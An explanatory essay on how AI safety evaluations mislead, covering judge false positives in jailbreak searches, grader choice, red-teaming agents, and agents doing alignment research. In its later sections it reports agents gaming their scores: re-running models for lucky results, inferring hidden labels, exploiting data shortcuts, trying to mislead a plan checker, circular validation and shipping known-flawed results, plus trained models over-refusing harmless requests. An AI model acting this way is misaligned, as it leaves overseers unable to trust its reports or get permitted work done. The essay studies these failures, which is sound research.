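### Fifty attempts on a harmless case

Suppose a program makes up to 50 attempts on each of 100 cases, and every reply it gets is harmless. The judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and the search stops at the first flag. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that a case ends with a flag is

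1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

The researchers would therefore report failures in about 39 of the 100 cases, although there are none. Nguyen and colleagues give the same calculation as a warning. During the search, the judge would grade about 3,950 replies and get 99% right, so checking its accuracy on individual replies would not reveal the problem.

The errors may not be independent. If one confusing case caused them all, the judge would flag only that case, and the researchers would report a single failure. But a guided search could also lead them to report more than 39. The 1% error rate applies to the kind of replies used to test the judge, whereas the search keeps moving towards replies the judge scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

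Having a second judge check each flagged reply helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows the average number of failures reported among the 100 harmless cases.

| Procedure | Failures reported |
|---|---|
| One attempt per case, one judge | 1 |
| Up to 50 attempts, one judge | 39.5 |
| The same, then a second judge that repeats half of the first judge's mistakes | 20 |
| The same, then a second judge whose errors are independent and also 1% | 0.4 |
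| The same, then a person who makes no mistakes | 0 |

Human review is practical here because the person reads about 39 replies instead of nearly 4,000. It can't recover harmful replies that the first judge missed, because nobody looks at those again. A false alarm can also end the search early. If the judge wrongly flags the tenth reply and the reviewer rejects the flag, the case counts as safe even though the program never made the other 40 attempts. The researchers could resume the search after each rejection, but the reviewer would then be part of the stopping rule and would have several chances to make a mistake on the same case.

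### Regrading the reported successes

Some pattern-matching scorers count a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. Others look for signs of compliance, such as an agreeable opening. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successes, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that such scorers flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of other replies. At those rates, if one reply in 100 is a real success, only about 3% of flagged replies are real successes.

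Two projects from 2024 gave researchers better graders. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, supplied a common set of harmful requests and a trained classifier, so that different search methods could face the same test. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, set out to measure whether a reply was useful to the person asking. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, 0 if not) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is. The score is

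(1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

Some graders give a 0 both to refusals and to replies that comply but are as vague and unconvincing as possible. With graders like these, researchers can use one judge to guide a search and another to count the successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found HarmBench's classifier competitive with newer graders, while those that relied mainly on a single verdict from a language model did worse.

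The choice of grader can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack succeeded in 96% of cases when the grader looked for refusal phrases, and in 2.7% when Qwen3-30B graded the replies using StrongREJECT's instructions. In a review of 50 of one model's replies to this attack, 31 had only translated the request into English, which explains much of the gap.

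Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, without any attack. They compared the success rate with one reply per request to the rate when a success in any of 100 replies counted.

| Grader | One reply | Any of 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 0% | 50% |
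| Informal review by one of the researchers | – | 42% |

If the informal review is roughly right, asking repeatedly exposed real failures that a single reply would have missed. But it also gave the graders more chances to be wrong, and the weakest grader more than doubled the rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human graders on a larger scale. Its researchers ran five search methods on four open models and kept only the replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged. People then graded 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, with 3 or above counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were not, so 78% of the flags were wrong. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also says that replies became scarcer as the harm grade rose, which fits the counts.)

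The researchers then gave 2,746 of the flagged replies, half of them harmful, to four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier. These judges were right only 51% to 59% of the time, where guessing would average 50%. They would probably do better on ordinary replies, because one judge had already flagged every reply in this sample. But a second judge checking reported successes sees only replies like these. The judges also shared many errors. When all the others were wrong, a judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time. This makes the table's 20 false failures a more realistic expectation than 0.4.

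One of the five methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed. That correction tends to understate the success of a method that collects many flagged replies for the same request, since only one of them has to be truly harmful for the method to succeed. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by estimating the chance that at least one flagged reply per request was truly harmful, after two people regraded 400 flagged replies. The researchers found that false flags often distorted repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most runs produced several harmful replies.

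Both papers give a reason to change the stopping rule. If 22% of flagged replies are truly harmful, a search that stops at the first flag has a 22% chance of finding a real failure. If it continues until it has five flagged replies, the chance that at least one is real rises to about 70%, provided the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for this reason, although a person still has to find out which ones are real.

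Giving the search its own scorer may make little difference if the scorer resembles the grader. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier experiment in which one classifier picked the most harmful-looking reply and another decided whether it counted as a success. The developers had trained both classifiers in the same way, on different data from the same distribution. The separate scorer lowered the success rate only modestly compared with using the grader for both jobs.

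In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) kept selection and grading separate for realism but not for concerning behaviour. They let Petri run long audits that branched into several conversations, then picked one branch from each audit. They chose the most realistic branch by comparing the branches with one set of real transcripts, and reported its realism against a different set. They chose the most concerning branch by its score for concerning behaviour, and reported that same score. It was higher than in ordinary audits, as one would expect when choosing the highest of several noisy scores. Choosing this way makes sense for finding the worst behaviour an audit can produce, but the score doesn't estimate how the model usually behaves.

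### Existence, rate and absence

Giving one judge all three jobs does less harm when researchers only want to show that a failure exists. They need just one verified example, and it doesn't matter how they found it. Searching where a hypothesis predicts trouble is therefore a legitimate way to find failures, though a poor way to measure how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as a type of "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which needed a person to review what it found, is an example of this use.

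The example does need verifying. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that a model is capable of it by 1/ε, where ε is the false-positive probability of the whole procedure. If the judge errs 1% of the time, this factor is 100 for a single reply but only 2.5 for the 50-attempt search, where ε is 0.395. A person can recover most of the lost evidence by reading the reply and confirming that it is harmful.

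Verified examples can give a failure rate only if researchers fix the cases and the number of attempts without using the search results. Otherwise the rate depends on how hard they looked. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%, because the first got credit if any of its 392 replies succeeded, while the second had only one reply. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies have a 98% chance of including at least one success. A rate for 392 attempts can help estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it isn't comparable with a rate for one attempt.

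They also suggest comparing any new method with simply repeating the request. When they sent each unaltered request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a setting that made its replies unusually varied, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The requests may not represent the behaviour researchers want to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the earlier study had used to test for forbidden political activities. Complying with only one of them would clearly have broken the developer's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Even with a perfectly accurate judge, the success rate on these requests is weak evidence of how often the model breaks the policy.

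A clean result on a fixed set of prompts can show that failures are probably rarer than some rate, though no amount of testing can show that none remain. If 1% of replies were harmful, 299 independent prompts would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful reply. Ruling out rarer failure rates takes far more prompts. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely when the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 as when it is 1 in 2,000, so it does little to distinguish the two rates.

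A search that finds nothing can be stronger evidence of safety than a clean benchmark result, but only if the search would usually succeed against an unsafe model and usually fail against a safe one. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed search then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, perhaps because the judge eventually flags something in almost any long search, a failed search is no evidence of safety. Researchers therefore also need to run the search on harmless models, which AuditBench, for example, doesn't include.

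### Failures that existing tests miss

A search can only find failures among the cases it tries. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) introduces SafeAudit, which looks for gaps in safety benchmarks for agents that use tools such as email or online banking. SafeAudit first has a language model list sequences of tool calls that a user might plausibly set off, rather than asking it for dangerous situations straight away. The model then looks for places where each sequence could go wrong, such as a search returning two matching contacts or the agent not checking whether a payment went through. SafeAudit then varies the user and the situation to produce 500 test cases for each environment.

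To find out which new cases an existing benchmark does not cover, Chen and colleagues turn the benchmark into a short list of safety rules. They choose the rules so that an agent instructed to follow them no longer fails the benchmark's own cases. They then add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and run the new cases. A case counts as uncovered if a judge still considers the agent's behaviour unsafe after the last rule is added. The table shows the share of uncovered cases, averaged over four environments per benchmark.

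| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the results as more than 20% of unsafe behaviours left uncovered, but every figure for AgentHarm was below 20%, and the newer GPT-5 had rates of 7% to 13% in five environments. The percentages are also shares of SafeAudit's own test cases, so a different generator would give different figures. Nobody knows what share of all unsafe behaviours the benchmarks miss. The results do show that the gaps exist, and that rules derived from a benchmark can leave an agent unsafe in situations the benchmark didn't include.

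The judge has less influence here than in the 50-attempt search. It doesn't guide the choice of cases, and a case drops out as soon as the judge labels the behaviour safe, so an occasional false alarm is unlikely to survive every rule, though a consistent mistake would. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement in four environments with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The uncovered share fell from 56% to 46% in one and from 63% to 55% in another, rose from 38% to 44% in a third, and barely changed in the fourth.

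As SafeAudit generates more cases, the uncovered share rises and then levels off. The plateau may only mean the generator has stopped producing new kinds of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest using the results so far to decide which kinds to generate next. That would probably find gaps faster, but the same judge would then guide the search and count its successes.

People who use red-teaming agents have noticed that the agents need testing too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026), 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested inputs, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted reports. With this help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of strategies a student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3.

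The students decided what counted as a success, but they could see the agents' assessments. When the flagging agent reported a failure, the students recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. However, the agent flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. More lenient judging may still explain some of the rise in success. Park and colleagues suggest having experts grade the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

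Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online retail. One said the job is now "to manage the red teaming agents". Another worried that generated inputs "converge upon averages", so that the agents would keep testing similar things. The practitioners wanted to know how recent the agents' strategies were and why an agent had suggested a particular input, and they questioned the flagging agent's reliability. Four interviews can't show how common these concerns are, but they point to a practical problem with repeated audits. If a chatbot seems to fail less often after an update, the chatbot may have improved, the flagging agent may have changed, or the suggested attacks may have become outdated. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording the versions of the auditing agents and regularly testing those agents along with the chatbot.

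## Alignment research done by agents that optimise a benchmark

Some AI agents now do alignment research that tries to change a model's behaviour instead of just describing it. An agent proposes a way to train the model, tries it, checks the model's score on a benchmark and proposes something else. Repeating this and keeping the changes that raise the score is called *hill-climbing*. Unlike an auditor, whose conclusion researchers can test in several ways, a research agent reports a training method and the same benchmark score it used to find that method.

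The agent has one advantage over a vision auditor like SAIA because its benchmark existed before it proposed any methods, so those methods can't influence the questions. But the agent may try hundreds of methods on those questions. The one it keeps may have scored well by luck, or it may suit the benchmark better than the problem the benchmark is meant to represent.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

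In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model had to decide which of two chatbot answers was better. A 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the agents looked for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on those labels.

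The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. Let *W* be the weak teacher's performance on the test, *C* the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and *S* its performance after training with the proposed method. Then

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75, and one that only gets it to the teacher's 60% has a PGR of 0.

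Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents' 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000.

The agents never had the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning data for choosing between methods. The 0.97 is the highest of many scores that the agents were trying to raise, so the same method would probably score somewhat lower on new examples.

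Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped the agents from exploiting the scores only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still exploited the scores.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, describes tests of whether two of the methods also worked for judging mathematical solutions and computer programs. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the code score of the human-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

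The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method's success on the chat data wasn't just luck. It may be slightly too high, because Wen and colleagues allowed themselves to adjust the method's settings, but not its design, for the new tasks. If they chose the settings by looking at the new scores, they repeated the original problem on a much smaller scale.

In a less successful trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found a good way to draw out the knowledge already in the larger model, and they tried only one simple way of prompting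 it.

### Lucky seeds and shortcuts

Some of the agents' high scores did not come from better training methods. Training a model twice with different random numbers, or *seeds*, produces two slightly different models. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation of models. The agent was selecting on a noisy score, and the problem was worse because each lucky result became the starting point for the next.

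Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels from the scores the server returned. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw which ones worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

Other agents found shortcuts in the data. In maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. For code, the researchers had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the answer. The agents grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them, then found which groups were more often correct.

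A shortcut like this can produce accurate predictions, and the PGR rises with accuracy however a method achieves it. But a method that ignores the teacher doesn't help with learning from a weak teacher.

To catch methods that fit only the training data, the researchers gave each task a second set of test questions that differed from the training questions. The maths questions came from a competition called AIME, and the coding questions were harder problems. Shortcut methods did well on these too, probably because the new questions preserved the pattern behind the shortcut. The most common answer to a harder problem may still be right, and a program that solves one may still show which model wrote it. Changing the questions exposes a shortcut only if the change breaks the pattern it relies on, just as a second image generator exposes the classroom hypothesis only if it sometimes leaves out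 the blackboard.

Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. But the researchers had anticipated none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The main experiment therefore used the chat data, which had proved harder to exploit. Wen and colleagues recommend that future agents work on several datasets at once and that researchers test the resulting methods on new datasets.

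### Ten alignment failures and three kinds of test

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a separate small open model, writing programs that each trained the model for about half an hour. Across all ten behaviours, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

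For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise their scores on three to five measures, mostly from different public benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, with the score set to zero if any share was zero or negative. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. The ordinary average would be 53%, but the method scores 0. An agent therefore can't score well by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

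The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but saw none of the test questions. Chen and colleagues kept two further tests away from them:

| Test | Did the agents receive scores? | What the researchers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public measures | Yes | Guiding the search |
| One hidden benchmark | No | Choosing among the leading methods |
| Petri's simulated conversations | No | Final test |

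For each of the ten behaviours, the method that scored highest on the public benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This was a fair test because nobody had used the hidden scores to pick those methods. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, and treated the hidden benchmark as a validation set from then on. They tested the chosen methods with Petri because they had not used it for selection.

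Some of the hidden benchmarks were closer to the public ones than others. For power seeking, the hidden test used different text-based games from the same collection the agents had worked on. For prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text the model has to process, the hidden test put the model in a new setting in which it used tools.

Petri resembled the public benchmarks least. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a description of the bad behaviour, invented new situations that might provoke it, and scored the tested model's worst moment in each conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The training method had no influence on the situations, which is a big improvement on SAIA's grade. But the same model invented the situations and judged the replies, so it could miss a form of deception it doesn't recognise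 at both steps.

Chen and colleagues report that, on the benchmarks that guided the search, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). These figures are probably a little too high, as they acknowledge when comparing the agents with 28 human researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each one, but it was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 methods, and the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

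The study also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but this check was lenient. It ruled out a method only if the trained model scored clearly below the untrained one on a test of knowledge, maths or instruction-following. The instruction-following test had 200 questions, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. An agent that can raise the safety score by giving up some instruction-following has a reason to give up most of what the check allows.

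### Why one benchmark was not enough

To test whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not worked on, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so on the second the trained model was more vulnerable than before. If those two had counted towards the score, the geometric mean would have been zero.

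They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents. Each team tried to improve on one benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453 of them. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap in the HarmBench team, 24% in the JailbreakBench team and 79% in the StrongREJECT team.

Almost none of this carried over when the researchers tested each team's winner on three other measures, one of which was how often the model still answered harmless requests. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team. The winner typically improved on one of the measures and got worse on the other two.

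This result matters because the main study's design is supposed to make overfitting impossible. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent can't overfit a benchmark if it never sees the test examples. Hiding the examples stops the agent from copying answers, but it can still learn from each score which kinds of training suit the benchmark's format and style of attack. An agent that keeps whatever raises the score will gradually specialise in that format and style. Testing it on new questions from the same benchmark would not reveal this.

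A single jailbreak benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour, since a model can score very well by refusing nearly everything. The researchers therefore rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench and 95% on StrongREJECT, while the accepted ones closed 29% and 43%. One rejected method left a model answering only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

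Using several benchmarks helps researchers detect a method that works on only one of them, but it helps much less when the same undesirable change raises scores on all of them. Every jailbreak benchmark counts refusing a harmful request as a success, so a model that refused everything could improve on all of them. The researchers would still need the separate check on harmless requests to notice the excessive refusals.

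### How much of the gain Petri confirmed

Chen and colleagues checked, for two behaviours, whether methods that score higher on the benchmark also do better in Petri's conversations. They ran 100 audits on each of four methods from different parts of the rankings. The table shows the average Petri scores, where lower is safer.

| Method's position on the public benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
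|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking achieved nearly all the improvement. For deception, the winner did no better than the median method, and the small difference between them could be chance. The weakest method on deception left the model worse than no training would have, even though its benchmark score was above zero.

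The later gains on the benchmarks may have come partly from luck or from features peculiar to those benchmarks. Or the better methods may really have been safer, in ways that Petri's situations couldn't detect. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to show whether the improvement stops or just slows down.

In another experiment, agents could train only methods that a language model judged sufficiently surprising. For sycophancy, the best of these methods beat the original winner on the public benchmarks but did worse in Petri's conversations, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, the surprising method had similar benchmark scores to the original one but was far safer in Petri's conversations. A researcher who saw only the scores the agents were optimising would have misjudged both comparisons.

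### Re-running a model and hoping

After each run, a language model read the agents' reasoning and actions to look for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases in full. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, some of which involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans.

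Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour. It was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, and Chen and colleagues did not choose it as a final result.

The count includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on its score might manipulate the evaluation or select favourable runs in ways that are harder to detect.

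Even without re-runs, a team that submits 150 different models and keeps the best score benefits from noise, and it breaks no rule by doing so. The main protection against both re-runs and this kind of selection was that the agents had no access to the hidden benchmark or Petri.

### Petri as the target

In the study's last experiment, the Petri score was both the target of optimisation and the reported result. Chen and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Claude Opus 4.8, after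 all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72% of the gap.

The researchers used Petri because they wanted to improve ten behaviours at once. Benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations for every attempt, whereas a single set of Petri conversations can be scored for all ten behaviours. They also considered conversations a better test of a model that people already use as an agent.

But the 65% is much weaker evidence than the Petri results for the ten small models, where nobody had used Petri to choose a method. The agent that reported the 65% had seen Petri scores, designed new training data in response, and reported the highest score it found. Some of the 65% may come from luck, and some from training data that suits Petri's style of conversation in particular. The experiments with a single benchmark show how large this effect can be, although an auditor that invents varied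 situations should be harder to overfit than a fixed benchmark.

The comparison with 72% also favours the agent's model. Chen and colleagues don't present the released model's score as the best of 50 attempts on this audit, and Anthropic presumably trained that model for many purposes the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues caution that they corrected and measured only ten behaviours, so the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall.

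They ran the same kind of experiment for a week on each of two open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and these runs show what happens when agents push against such a test. If a method improves *k* of the ten behaviours, its score is

(*k* / 10) × the geometric mean of the *k* improvements

A method that closes 20% of the gap on all ten behaviours scores 20%, while one that closes 80% on a single behaviour scores only 8%. The formula doesn't subtract for behaviours that get worse, so the researchers separately rejected any method that significantly worsened one.

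They also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or suspect more often that it was being tested. These checks were necessary because, on the 32-billion-parameter model, the best rejected method scored 48.0% and the best accepted one 21.6%. The rejected method made the model safer on nine of the ten behaviours, but the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved excessive refusal.

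However, the checks were not independent of the score, because the same judge assessed refusal, suspicion and safety from the same conversations. If the judge did not count evasive answers as refusals, a model could gain safety points by evading and still pass the refusal check.

The winning models barely passed the check for excessive refusal. The judge rated this from 1 to 10, and a model failed if its average rating exceeded the limit by more than the margin of error. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the limit was 1.024, and the winner averaged 1.047 with a margin of error that reached down to exactly 1.024. The winner on the 72-billion-parameter model passed by 0.001. When hundreds of models compete for the highest score and refusing more is the easiest way to raise it, the winner is likely to be one that passed the check partly by luck. Either winner might have failed on a new set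 of conversations.

Chen and colleagues describe all these tests as only proxies for how a model will behave in real use. They haven't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In the main experiments, they checked general abilities in only three areas, so a method could have damaged abilities in other areas.

A better final test for the Opus experiment would be one that the agent hadn't been optimising, because running Petri again on the winner would correct only for luck. The public benchmarks could be that test, reversing the roles from the main experiments, though many may be too easy for such a capable model.

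### When the agent also supplies the data

The agents in both Anthropic studies worked towards scores on tests that other people had made. In many research projects there is no such test, and the agent has to design its own. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do in that position. The study turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks and gave each task to eight combinations of model and agent software, for 800 runs in total. Thirty tasks had a numerical target. The other 70 described an open question and left the agent to decide how to answer it.

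An agent based on Claude Opus 5 then inspected the code, data, logs and final report from every run and sorted the flaws it found into 45 categories. One category, *circular validation and shortcut reliance*, covers "evaluating a model on its own synthetic outputs or relying on unintended shortcuts". The agent found this flaw in 552 of the 800 runs (69%), and it was among the ten most common failures for every combination of model and software.

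The 69% includes shortcuts as well as circular testing. In one example of a shortcut, an agent had to learn from noisy observations how a simulated physical system changes over time. It recognised the system and wrote the known equations into its program, including the exact constant used to generate the data. Its error was zero, compared with 0.21 for the best published method, but it had learned nothing from the observations. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that ignored the weak teacher.

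The count also depends on the judge's instructions. Fei and colleagues told it to find 25 to 40 separate problems in a typical run, and if its analysis failed an automatic quality check, the next attempt had to list at least five more. Those instructions could lead it to report doubtful problems, though it had to support each one with evidence such as a line number or a file.

On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, 85% of the judge's labels were correct, and it found 81% of the failures the experts identified. If those rates held for this category, the incorrect labels and missed failures would roughly cancel out, and the true figure would be about 584 runs. But Fei and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy for individual categories. The experts also refined the categories on the same 50 runs, so agreement may be lower on the rest.

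The problem took a different form when agents were given a numerical target. In one such task, an agent chose the cut-offs for programs that detect attacks on computer networks. It submitted cut-offs to the scoring service 128 times and kept the ones with the highest accuracy on the hidden test, much as Wen and colleagues' agents had picked their seeds.

Without a target, an agent could create data in which its hypothesis was bound to succeed. One agent studied the order in which several chemical compounds decompose when heated. It knew the published temperatures and adjusted its model until the model reproduced them. It then reported the close match as support for a mechanism it had discovered. An automatic grader gave the agent's conclusion 0.9 out of 1 because it was close to the published one.

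Another agent investigated whether asking students to design an ideal city reveals their misconceptions about urban geography. It had no students' designs to study, so it wrote a model that generated artificial ones and chose how strongly a misconception would affect a design. It then trained a classifier to detect the misconceptions and reported an AUC of about 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5, as evidence that the exercise works. But because the agent had built the relationship into the data, the score could only show that the classifier had found some of what the agent had put there. In reviewing its own work, the agent wrote that its model "can always 'win' and never refutes itself", but it left the conclusion unchanged.

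Fei and colleagues report that in 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw during its own review and still delivered the work without correcting it. An agent that can describe the circularity in its test may therefore still need a rule, enforced from outside, that stops it from reporting the result until it has run a different test.
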